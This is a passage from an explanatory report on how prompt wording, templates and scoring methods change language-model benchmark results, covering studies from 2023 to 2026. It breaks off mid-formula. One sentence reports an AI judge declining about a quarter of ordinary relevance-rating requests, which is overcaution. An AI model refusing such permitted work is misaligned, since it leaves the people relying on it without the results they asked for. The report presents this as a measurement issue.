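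Across 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, higher than the often-quoted 76. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The two medians aren't strictly comparable because Sclar and colleagues scored the models differently. They used the probabilities LLaMA-2 gave the answer options, but they couldn't get these for GPT-3.5, so they checked how its reply began.

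The researchers found no format that was good for every model. A developer also could not easily reach a good format through small improvements. When the researchers made two changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected by chance.

The choice of format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under a second format 14% of the time. Both leads were often statistically significant, so two researchers using different templates could have reported different models as the clear winner.

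He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, made larger changes by putting the same content into plain text, Markdown (a light markup for headings and lists), and two structured data formats, JSON and YAML. They tested two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on knowledge questions, programming and code translation. On MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored highest with JSON (59.7%) and lowest with Markdown (50.0%). The newer version of GPT-4 scored highest with Markdown (81.2%) and lowest with JSON (73.9%).

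The largest gap in the experiment came from a GPT-4 model, although the abstract describes GPT-4 as more robust than GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the older GPT-4 version scored 76.2% with a plain-text prompt and 22.0% with a JSON prompt. The same model's score varied by only 3.5 points on MMLU. The JSON prompt may have led the model to return code in a form that the scoring program couldn't run. If so, the drop is weak evidence about its programming ability.

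He and colleagues also counted how often two layouts produced the same reply. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU at temperature zero, Markdown and JSON prompts produced identical replies on only 16% of questions. Two random picks among four letters would agree 25% of the time, so the count probably includes differences in phrasing as well as in the option chosen.

### Paraphrases

Mizrahi and colleagues paraphrased the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. According to Sadrieh, they evaluated over 6.5 million instances, or roughly 8,300 per model per task if every model did every task. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking. The Falcon model's rhyming scores, described earlier, come from this experiment.

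Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small set of open-ended user requests and gave all eleven wordings to ChatGPT and six open models. Because open-ended replies have no answer key, an evaluator estimated the probability that each reply was better than a reference model's. For Llama-2-70B-chat, this win rate was 9.4% with the worst wording of each request and 54.9% with the best, a gap of 45.48 points.

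That gap isn't comparable with the spreads that Sclar and colleagues reported, because Cao and colleagues picked the best and worst wording separately for each request, then averaged across requests. No user would happen to use the worst of the eleven wordings for every request.

Sadrieh also reports the standard deviation across wordings, which gives a better idea of an ordinary user's experience. For the same model, it was 15.6 points. If eleven scores follow a bell-shaped distribution with that standard deviation, the highest and lowest will typically be about 50 points apart. The 45-point gap therefore describes roughly the same amount of variation as the standard deviation, but sounds far worse. Any randomness in the replies or in the evaluator's comparisons would increase both figures.

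### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Razavi and colleagues built PromptSET, a dataset of 11,469 trivia questions with nine paraphrases each. Two small open models from 2024, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral-nemo, wrote the paraphrases and answered them. The models answered some questions correctly under only one wording, others under all ten, and many somewhere in between. When a model got the original wording right, it usually got most of the paraphrases right too.

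The main aim was to predict which wordings would succeed, and the predictions were poor. On the harder of the two question sets, the reported scores imply that only about 11% of wordings got a correct answer. LLaMA, asked to judge in advance, predicted success for about 93% of them. The most accurate predictor, a separate model trained for the purpose, was right 71% of the time, but a program that always predicted failure would have been right 89% of the time. Neither LLaMA nor the other predictors would give a user much help in judging beforehand whether a wording will work. Because some of the paraphrases also changed the question, PromptSET probably overstates the effect of wording alone.

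*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, from June 2026, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, using 100 questions for each kind of prompt change. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% with the original wording to about 96% when synonyms replaced medical terms, and to 93–95% when the sentence structure changed. These results are much milder than the abstract's claim that the models "often break down" when sentences are reordered.

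With 100 questions, a three-point drop means three questions, which could easily be chance. Some of the substitutions are also doubtful. In the paper's example, "auscultation" becomes "stethoscope", which replaces an examination with the instrument used for it. The study is recent but tests older models, and it offers only weak evidence that rewording alone makes medical models dangerous.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and found that prompts that scored higher also had scores that varied less. It attributes this pattern to technical terms from the relevant field and explicit instructions. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

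Romanou and colleagues ran the broadest recent experiment, with over 1,800 runs on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They changed the prompts in four ways: word-level changes, such as typing errors and split or merged words; padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the prompt; added context, meaning personas, emotional phrases or explanations; and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows the accuracy lost, in points, on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

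| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks, so a typical change lowers scores by less. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2%. The paper's headline loss of about 21% matches the figure for padding on the smallest Llama model, and neither commercial model lost nearly that much. GPT-5 ran with minimal internal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues say its results are a lower bound on its performance.

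A single kind of change to the prompt altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. This is less drastic than it sounds because the main comparison has eight models, and a swap between any two of them changes the ranking, however close their scores were.

Romanou and colleagues also report that rewording accounts for up to half of a model's performance variance. They mark each answer 1 or 0 and split the variance of these marks into two parts. One part comes from some questions being harder than others, and the other from the same question getting different marks under different wordings. In the earlier invented grid of four questions and three wordings, rewording accounts for 44% of the variance, even though every wording scored 50%.

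This share can be large simply because a model is good, so it doesn't mean that half of the model's score depends on wording. Suppose a model answers 90 questions correctly under every wording and another 10 correctly under half of the wordings. Wording then accounts for 53% of the variance. If a weaker model has the same 10 unstable questions but always gets 50 others right and the remaining 40 wrong, the share is 10%. Rewording affects 10 questions in both cases, so a buyer would learn more from the number of unstable questions than from the share of variance. The share also includes any repeat variation.

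The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were among the leading commercial models of 2025, and both were still sensitive to prompt wording. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may be more or less sensitive than the ones tested.

### Kinds of change and kinds of task

Chatterjee and colleagues compared the effects of three kinds of change on two kinds of task. They tested eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all from 2024 or earlier. The tasks were the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and 5,000 open-ended requests from a dataset called Alpaca. Each prompt had 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases. Their index, POSIX, measures how much the probability of a given reply shifts when the wording changes. These are the values for the chat version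 of Llama 3 8B:

| Change | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Template | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| Paraphrase | 0.13 | 0.41 |

A value of 1.05 means that a new template typically multiplied or divided the probability of the reply by about 2.9 for each token. For paraphrases of multiple-choice questions, the factor was only about 1.1. Templates had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions for all eight models. Paraphrases had the largest effect on open-ended requests for all but the two OLMo models.

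One likely reason is the length of the reply. On MMLU, the researchers looked at only five tokens of output, and the template can determine whether those tokens start with a letter, a bracket or the word "The". Such a change shifts the probabilities a great deal without changing which option the model picks. An open-ended reply depends more on how the model interprets the request. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore advise working on the template for multiple-choice tasks and on the phrasing for open-ended ones.

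Romanou and colleagues' results partly agree with this. On multiple-choice questions, paraphrasing lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and most of the open models in their main comparison by less than one point. GPT-5 was a clear exception, losing 5.7 points. They note that their paraphrases may also have made the questions easier. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and it tends to use standard, tidy language.

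The two experiments' results on spelling seem to conflict. Misspellings barely changed Chatterjee and colleagues' index on multiple-choice questions, yet word-level changes were among the most harmful in the newer experiment. Much of the difference could come from the measures. The index averages over prompts with one, two, four or eight misspelled tokens, while the table of losses uses the most harmful word-level change on each benchmark. Word-level changes also include split and merged words. Romanou and colleagues also found that more errors of the same kind were more harmful. A claim that a model is "robust to typos" should therefore specify the number and kind of typos.

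Rewording can also improve results. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) applied 26 kinds of linguistic change to the prompts of various tasks, using models from 2024. Vocabulary changes gave the largest median gain, 1.26%, followed by grammar changes at 1.19%. The best kind of change depended on the task. Vocabulary changes helped most in tasks that depend on vocabulary, such as finding the names of people and places in a text.

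A military request for a course of action is open-ended. The comparison by task type suggests that testers of a tool that handles such requests should give paraphrases at least as much attention as layout. Most published experiments, however, use multiple-choice questions because they are easy to mark. The evidence for open-ended requests comes mainly from small or old models, and nearly all of it relies on probabilities or an evaluator's preferences, which don't show whether a recommendation changed.

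### Extreme wordings and ordinary users

None of these experiments measures how often users will get a bad answer because of how they phrased a request. To estimate that, a researcher would need to know which phrasings people use and how often they use each one. A search such as FormatSpread measures the gap in scores between the best and worst formats. If 319 formats scored 80% and one scored 10%, the spread would be 70 points, but a user who picked a format at random would have a 1 in 320 chance of getting the bad one.

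Sclar and colleagues argue that the worst case still matters when a model does socially sensitive work, because an ordinary user might run into it. That argument gets stronger as the number of users grows. If a tool handles 1,000 requests a day, a wording that appears once in 320 requests will appear about three times a day. The acceptable rate depends on what the tool is used for.

The average loss in an experiment could also be smaller than the loss in use, even when the largest gap overstates that loss. Most experiments apply one kind of change at a time, while a hurried message may combine abbreviations, a missing word and two typing errors. Language models also wrote many of the paraphrases, which may be less varied than what people would write.

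Another problem with public benchmarks is that a model may have seen the original wording of a question during training. Razavi and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer correctly when a paraphrase was closer to the original, and they suggest that familiarity with the training data is the reason. If so, part of the drop in accuracy under rewording comes from losing an advantage that the model would not have on a new question. However, paraphrases further from the original are also more likely to have changed the question's meaning, which could also explain the result.

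Figures from different experiments are also hard to combine. Tran points out that each research team tends to write its own software for changing the prompts, and small differences in that software make the results hard to compare directly. A "typo" may be one swapped letter in one experiment and eight damaged words in another. *Flaw or Artifact?* argues that the scoring method matters too.

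## Experiments that change how answers are scored

Many of the experiments above used rule-based scoring, in which a program looks for patterns in the reply or compares the probabilities of the answer options. If rewording a prompt makes the program miss a correct answer, the result looks like prompt sensitivity even though the model was right both times. *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025) measured how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from such scoring errors.

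### How a rule marks a correct answer wrong

On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about novels and film scripts, the usual scoring rule counts the words that a reply shares with the reference answer. The reply "Fifty years" shares one of its two words with the reference "50 years", so it scores 0.5 even though it is right. A prompt that makes the model write numbers as digits would score better on this question than one that makes it spell them out.

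Programs that score multiple-choice tests often compare the probabilities the model assigns to each option and count the highest as its answer, without having the model write a reply. This works well when the model is about to write a letter. But one template in the experiment asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction will start with "I", so all four letters have tiny probabilities at that position, and comparing them there reveals little about which option the model would have named. Pecher and colleagues found a similar problem with prompts that barely state the task.

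### The same models with a different marker

*Flaw or Artifact?* tested four small open models from 2024 (LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma-2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The newest dates from April 2025, so all seven are well behind today's models.

The experiments used six benchmarks. Three were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, which cover basic science, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level questions. The other three required written answers: NarrativeQA, the mathematics problems of MATH, and the short factual questions of SimpleQA. Each benchmark had 12 templates, written with help from GPT-4o. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the reply format and the option labels, which were letters in eight templates and numbers in four. The NarrativeQA templates varied much more. For example, one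 imitated a game show, and another opened with "Intel received."

The model judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash. It received the question, the reference answer and one reply at a time, and decided whether the reply matched the reference answer. For multiple-choice questions, its instructions were to ignore any explanation and consider only the final choice.

With rule-based scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

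An accuracy of 25% is no better than guessing. The scoring probably failed, since a new layout is unlikely to have erased all of Gemma-2's knowledge of science. The spread of the results supports this. When accuracies cover a range of 65 points, their standard deviation can't exceed 32.5 points, and it can reach 28 only if most of the accuracies are near one end or the other. The scoring apparently worked with some templates and failed with others. Just changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the ranking of the four open models on this benchmark.

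The table shows the average rank correlation between templates (1 means identical rankings).

| Benchmark | Rule-based scoring | Model judge, same models | Model judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | Not tested |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | No rule available | – | 0.81 |

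On the multiple-choice benchmarks, rule-based scoring covered only the four open models, so the fair comparison is between the first two columns of numbers. The last column looks better partly because it includes the commercial models, which are much stronger. On ARC-Challenge, they averaged 94% to 96% and the open models 83% to 90%, so a change of template was unlikely to move an open model above a commercial one.

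For the four open models on GPQA Diamond, the correlation between rankings from different templates was only 0.50, even with the model judge. Someone choosing among similar small models for difficult work could therefore still get a different ranking by changing the template. On ARC-Challenge, the remaining disagreement could come from a single near-tie between LLaMA 3.1 and Ministral, which averaged 82.6% and 83.5%. If the two had swapped places under three of the 12 templates, the average correlation would have been 0.92, the reported figure.

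MATH is the exception, where the model judge brought almost no improvement. Its scoring program extracts the final answer from a marked place in the reply and uses algebra to check whether it equals the reference answer, so it can accept the same value written in another form. The problem is therefore crude scoring rules, and a tester with a good rule does not need a model judge.

The researchers also checked whether newer models had simply become more stable by rescoring answers from two older ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. For the Llama model, the standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56% because the judge accepted answers that the rules missed. For the Mistral model, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 points to 1.0. Rule-based scoring had exaggerated the older models' sensitivity too.

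### Errors in the figures and in the judge

As explained earlier, the paper's range for Gemma-2's judge-scored accuracy is inconsistent with its standard deviation. The range is probably the mistake, because the standard deviation was again about 0.005 when the researchers repeated the marking on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The paper also gives two values for the rule-based correlation on NarrativeQA, 0.40 in the text and 0.59 in the table. Neither error changes the main result.

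For six of the seven models, the standard deviation was nearly the same whichever judge marked the answers. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini marked its own answers. Most of the apparent prompt sensitivity in Gemini's self-marked results therefore came from the marking, even though a language model had replaced rule-based marking. The researchers describe the two judges' results as consistent, which is true of the rankings but not of Gemini's spread.

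### Questions that changed under human marking

To check the model judge, the researchers had three students mark a sample of the answers by hand. For each benchmark, they took 50 questions and one model's answers under all 12 templates, for 3,600 answers in total. The students marked each answer against the reference, and the majority mark counted. The table shows how many questions got a right answer under some templates and a wrong one under others.

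| Benchmark | Model | Questions whose correctness changed | Agreement between students and judge (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 14% | 0.98 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 20% | 1.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 48% | 0.98 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 34% | 0.67 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 32% | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 12% | 0.98 |
| All six | Both | 27% | 0.92 |

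The close agreement with the students shows that the judge marked answers well on most of these tasks. The researchers conclude from the sample that templates "have minimal impact on the answer correctness", because 73% of questions kept the same result throughout. But the result changed for the other 27%, and for nearly half of the questions on GPQA Diamond. A user asking one of those questions could have received a right or a wrong answer depending on the template.

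These changes are compatible with Gemma-2's tiny standard deviation on ARC-Challenge. Suppose that 140 questions in a test of 1,000 are unstable, and that the model answers each of them correctly with half of the templates, independently of the others. The number of correct answers would then have a standard deviation across templates of √(140 × ¼), or about 6 questions, which is 0.6% of the test. So if 14% of the questions flip more or less at random, we should expect a standard deviation of roughly half a point.

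Some of the changes have causes other than rewording. The MATH templates came with different worked examples, so the 32% there reflects the examples as well as the wording. On NarrativeQA, the students often disagreed, so some changes may come from the marking. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero but did not measure how much answers vary when the same prompt is run again. The samples are also small. With 50 questions, the 48% for GPQA Diamond has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

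### Stable accuracy with different answers

*On the Role of Prompt Multiplicity in LLM Hallucination Evaluation* (2025) calls this pattern "prompt multiplicity", meaning that different prompts produce similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. The term adapts an older idea from machine learning, that models with equal overall accuracy can make different predictions about particular people or cases.

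*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) measured prompt sensitivity in 16 open models on eight benchmarks of factual questions. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, only the order of the answer options was changed. Llama-2-13B-Chat had an average accuracy of about 35%, with a standard deviation across orders of under half a percentage point, but its chosen option changed on about 60% of the questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its choice changed on only 31%. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have considered the two models about equally good.

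One of the questions concerns a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. The base version of Llama-3-8B picked different drugs when the answer options were reordered. The instruction-tuned version (trained further to follow requests) always picked tetracycline, which is the wrong answer and has known risks in pregnancy. With the options in their original order, both models made the same mistake, so both would have received the same score for this question on an ordinary benchmark.

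Ganesh and colleagues count an answer as stable if two randomly chosen prompts agree on it at least 80% of the time. On Med-HALT and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, they report that accuracy was 25–30%, but only 15–20% of questions got answers that were both correct and stable. When the models were wrong on TruthfulQA, they mostly repeated the same false answer under every prompt. Their answers on Med-HALT changed much more often, which suggests guessing.

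This difference affects attempts to catch false answers automatically. Ganesh and colleagues tested four detection methods, most of which look for signs that the model is uncertain, on three benchmarks. The detection scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and benchmark, but between correct and incorrect answers in only six. A warning based on uncertainty might therefore flag the base model's changing choice of drug but miss the repeated choice of tetracycline.

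The 60% figure needs care, however, because it counts any change of option, including a switch from one wrong drug to another, whereas the abstract of the 2025 version describes answers changing between correct and incorrect. All 16 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their 35% accuracy shows that the questions were very hard for them. The program also picked each answer by comparing the probabilities of the options, the kind of scoring *Flaw or Artifact?* criticizes, so some of the changes might not have appeared in written replies. The human-marked sample is better evidence that answers really change, and the Med-HALT results are better evidence that accuracy scores can hide those changes.

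Ganesh and colleagues also found a source of instability outside the model and the scoring, which better scoring would not remove. When they added a program that looks up Wikipedia passages before the model answers, the model gave fewer wrong answers. But paraphrasing a question could make the program retrieve a different passage, and this happened much more often on questions with unstable answers.

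### Rewording the judge's instructions

If a language model scores the answers, its own prompt sensitivity can also affect the scores. *Flaw or Artifact?* could not detect this effect because it kept the judge's instructions the same across the 12 templates of each benchmark. For their benchmark, JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions while keeping the material being judged the same.

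JudgeSense has 880 items from existing datasets with human labels, and the results cover 25 judges from eight developers. There are four tasks:

- **Factuality:** whether a statement is correct, answered yes or no (250 items).
- **Coherence:** how well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 (250 items).
- **Relevance:** which of two passages better answers a query about COVID-19 (250 items).
- **Preference:** which of two chatbot replies is better (130 items).

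The rewordings are mild. For example, "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." is paired with "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." For relevance and preference judgments, every pair of texts appears in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first text gets exactly half right.

The table gives the average effect of wording (paraphrase agreement minus repeat agreement) for the judges that met the 0.90 cutoff.

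| Task | Judges included | Effect of wording | Clearly larger than 0.02 after grouping by developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | No |
| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | No |

For factuality, this means that rewording the instruction changed about six more verdicts in every hundred than running the same instruction again.

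The last column reports the stricter analysis. Bellibatlu and colleagues considered an effect smaller than 0.02 too small to matter in practice. If the 25 judges counted as independent evidence, the effect would be clearly larger than 0.02 on all four tasks. But seven of the judges come from Alibaba, and models from one developer tend to share training data and methods, so they may share the same weaknesses. Grouping the judges by developer made the estimates about 1.4 to 1.6 times less precise. The effect was then no longer clearly larger than 0.02 for preference and relevance, although preference missed only narrowly.

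An effect remained statistically detectable on all four tasks, but this is a weak finding because it doesn't establish the size of the effect, which is what matters. As Bellibatlu and colleagues explain, their measure is negative on average whenever two wordings produce even slightly different probabilities, so a large enough test would always detect an effect.

Much of the large effect for coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When the team grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. Most changes on the full scale were of one point. The same would presumably apply to a tool that rates threats from 1 to 5, where some rating changes would be minor and others would cross the threshold for action.

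The judges include models from 2026, some of which were much more stable than older ones. When the instruction for factuality was reworded, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on 89.6% of statements and Gemini 3.7 Flash on 97.6%. For coherence, the figures were 68.8% and 84.0%. But newer models were not always more stable. Llama 4 Scout was the least stable of the 16 judges with usable results on every task. Among three Qwen 3 models of different sizes, the largest was not consistently the most stable. The results include no OpenAI models.

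The software around a judge can matter as much as the wording. The team reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that here sent the model items in batches of fifty. On coherence, its paraphrase agreement fell by 0.23 and its repeat agreement by 0.31. Because repeat agreement fell further, the measured effect of wording shrank by about 40%, even though the judge had become less reliable. A test of the model alone would not have predicted its behavior inside the harness.

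Refusals caused another scoring problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined about a quarter of the requests to judge relevance, while Haiku declined none of the same requests. Sonnet also gave many replies that the scoring program couldn't read. Counting refusals as unreadable replies would have put Sonnet's format failure rate at about 42%, but the rate among the answers it attempted was 22%. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that Sonnet's relevance result is weak evidence about the effects of wording, and they leave it out of the average.

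### The withdrawn version of JudgeSense

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark after reviewers examined it. Its 75 items were written directly into the software, although the paper described them as taken from published benchmarks. The correct text came first in every comparison of two texts, so a judge that always answered "A" got a perfect score on these comparisons.

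A third fault made the judges appear sensitive to wording when they were not. One factuality instruction asked whether a response contained errors, while the others asked whether it was correct. A consistent judge would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, but the scoring counted this as a change of verdict. The faulty instruction produced nearly the same rate of changed verdicts for every judge, which helped the team identify the fault because real prompt sensitivity would have varied from model to model.

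In the earlier version, the team had also concluded that task type affects stability more than the choice of judge does, based on three judges, all from Anthropic. With 25 judges, the two factors were about equally important, and the team dropped the claim.

The new version is considerably better, and the team has published every prompt and reply. But the team chose the threshold of 0.02 after seeing the first judge's results, and no independent person or model checked that the 40 pairs of instructions call for the same judgment. Readers can check the pairs themselves, and most look as close in meaning as the two factuality questions quoted above.

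### How much is scoring and how much is the model

Crude scoring can account for almost all of the effect of prompt wording on average accuracy in multiple-choice benchmarks. Using a model judge removed more than 99% of the variance (the squared standard deviation) for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, and about 98% and 94% for the older Llama-2 and Mistral models. On MATH, where the scoring rules were already good, there was little for the judge to remove.

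The model's share is larger when changes are counted question by question. With rule-based scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge differed by 65 points between two templates, so at least 65% of the questions must have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With human marking, 14% changed. Scoring therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths or more of the changed questions on that benchmark, and the model accounts for the rest, including any variation from repeating the same prompt. This estimate comes from one small model and 50 hand-marked questions. The model's share could be much larger on harder material, since 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions changed even with human marking.

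JudgeSense gives separate evidence that some prompt sensitivity comes from the models themselves. Its judges had to answer with one word, letter or digit, which a simple program can read reliably in most cases, and the team subtracted the variation that appeared when the same prompt was repeated. Verdicts still changed with the wording, which contradicts any claim that prompt sensitivity is only an artifact of scoring. This doesn't refute the judge-scored results in *Flaw or Artifact?*, because the judges there checked replies against known answers, which is easier than deciding whether a statement is true without one.

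The very large spreads in earlier experiments deserve the most suspicion. Sclar and colleagues found a 76-point spread for LLaMA-2-13B by comparing the probabilities of answer options, and *Flaw or Artifact?* shows that such comparisons can fail completely under some templates. It did not rescore that experiment, so it is unknown how much of the spread came from the scoring method.

Whether a scoring failure matters in practice depends on who or what reads the output. A staff officer will understand "I have chosen option B", but a program that accepts only the letter "B" will reject that reply, and the tool will fail even though the model chose correctly.

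## Theory and studies of what happens inside the model

Rewording a prompt changes a model's answer when it shifts the model's scores enough for another option to overtake the top one. Liu and Chu estimate how large this shift can be, Qin and colleagues examine which combinations of input words lose or gain influence, and Zhuo and colleagues compare prompt sensitivity with the model's confidence in its answer.

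### How far a rewording can move a probability

Liu and Chu treat a language model as a continuous mathematical function. The model turns text into lists of numbers, called hidden states, which can vary smoothly even though text can't (there is nothing halfway between "quick" and "swift"). The part of the model from any layer onward is a function that takes a hidden state and returns the natural logarithm of the next token's probability. For multiple-choice questions, they use the token for the correct option.

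Their argument has four steps:

1. Run two wordings of a question through the model and subtract one hidden state from the other. Call the difference Δh.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log probability changes as each number in the hidden state changes.
3. Multiply each number in the gradient by the matching number in Δh and add up the results. For small differences, this sum is close to the actual change in log probability (a first-order Taylor expansion).
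4. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum can't exceed the length of the gradient times the length of Δh.

The result is an upper bound:

|change in ln P| ≤ length of gradient × length of Δh

A high bound allows a large change but does not guarantee one. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. If Δh is (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5, so the bound is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The change is 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5, the largest possible. If Δh is (0.4, −0.3), the bound is still 2.5, but the change is 3 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.3 = 0.

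The bound is also only approximate, because step 3 requires a small Δh. Liu and Chu assume that prompts with similar meanings have similar hidden states, but their measurements show the hidden states moving far apart. They acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

### What the hidden states show

Liu and Chu tested 11 open models with at most 4 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. They used 12 templates from Zhuo and colleagues and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states for two templates grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, so the bound increased. The bound also trended upward in the other 10 models.

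Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier. As a photo passed through most of ResNet's layers, its hidden state moved closer to those of other photos in the same class. They argue that language models lack this clustering, and that this is why equivalent prompts get different outputs.

The distances for ResNet and the language models aren't directly comparable. ResNet's hidden states were all scaled to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. The language models' hidden states weren't scaled this way, or a distance of 70 would be impossible. Each layer of a language model adds to the hidden state, which usually makes it longer. Two hidden states could therefore move further apart even while pointing in more similar directions.

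In most cases, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replaced words. This fits the large losses that Romanou and colleagues found for word-level changes. Chatterjee and colleagues found that paraphrases had more effect than misspellings on open-ended requests, but Liu and Chu's paraphrases replaced only one to three words. The main text and appendix of Liu and Chu's paper contradict each other on whether moving words matters more than replacing them.

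Liu and Chu also compared the bound with PromptSensiScore, the measure of how often correctness differs between wordings. Within each model family, models with a higher bound also had a higher score. Liu and Chu call the correlation strong in the abstract, but they give no coefficient in the text, and each family has only two or three models. This is therefore weak evidence that the bound tracks prompt sensitivity.

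### Changing a hidden state directly

Liu and Chu also ran an intervention to test for cause and effect. They ran one wording through the model, stopped at a chosen layer, replaced the hidden state with the one from the other wording, and let the model continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, without the intervention, the log probability of the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between wordings, so one probability was typically about 12 times the other. Replacing the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model cut the difference to 1.66 (a factor of about 5). Replacing it halfway through cut the difference to 1.06 (about 3), and at three quarters to 0.73 (about 2). The pattern was the same for every model and benchmark.

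The experiment shows that differences in hidden states cause differences in output, but this had to be true to some extent, because a model computes its output from its hidden states. Replacing the hidden states at every position in the prompt would have made the difference in output exactly zero. The experiment doesn't show why the hidden states separate, or that a lack of clustering is the cause.

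As with POSIX, probabilities can change a lot without changing the answer. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option. Part of the measured sensitivity may therefore come from the scoring problem described earlier, in which the reply doesn't start with an option letter. Two of Liu and Chu's results fit this explanation. The log probabilities of correct and incorrect options changed by similar amounts, and in nine of the 11 models the template explained more of the variation in token scores than the question did.

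*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examines the hidden states of a model whose answer changed with the wording. Llama 3.2 3B had to count repeated tokens, and the right answer was 10. It answered 14 with the original instruction, 8 with two rewordings and 10 with two others. The researchers converted the hidden state entering layer 26 into the number it most strongly suggested. That number was 10 for both the original instruction, where the model answered 14, and a "how many" wording, where it answered 10. For a "tally" wording, the number was 8, but the model answered 10. The number at this layer therefore did not determine the answer, and the researchers report each wording separately instead of proposing a single mechanism.

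*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looks for internal components that do the same job across different styles of prompt. The outputs of some attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between positions) translate into words that describe the task. For example, for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is", some heads give words like "cities".

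### Interactions between words

Qin and colleagues measure prompt sensitivity through interactions. An interaction is the effect a group of words has together, beyond the effects of the individual words and smaller groups within it. In their example, "He is a green hand", the words "green hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone.

To measure an interaction, they replace some of the words with a placeholder and record the model's score for the correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. The scores below are invented.

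| Words left visible | Score for "beginner" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "green" only | 0.2 |
| "hand" only | 0.1 |
| Both | 2.0 |

The interaction between the two words is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7. For a group of words S, the general formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) × v(S′)

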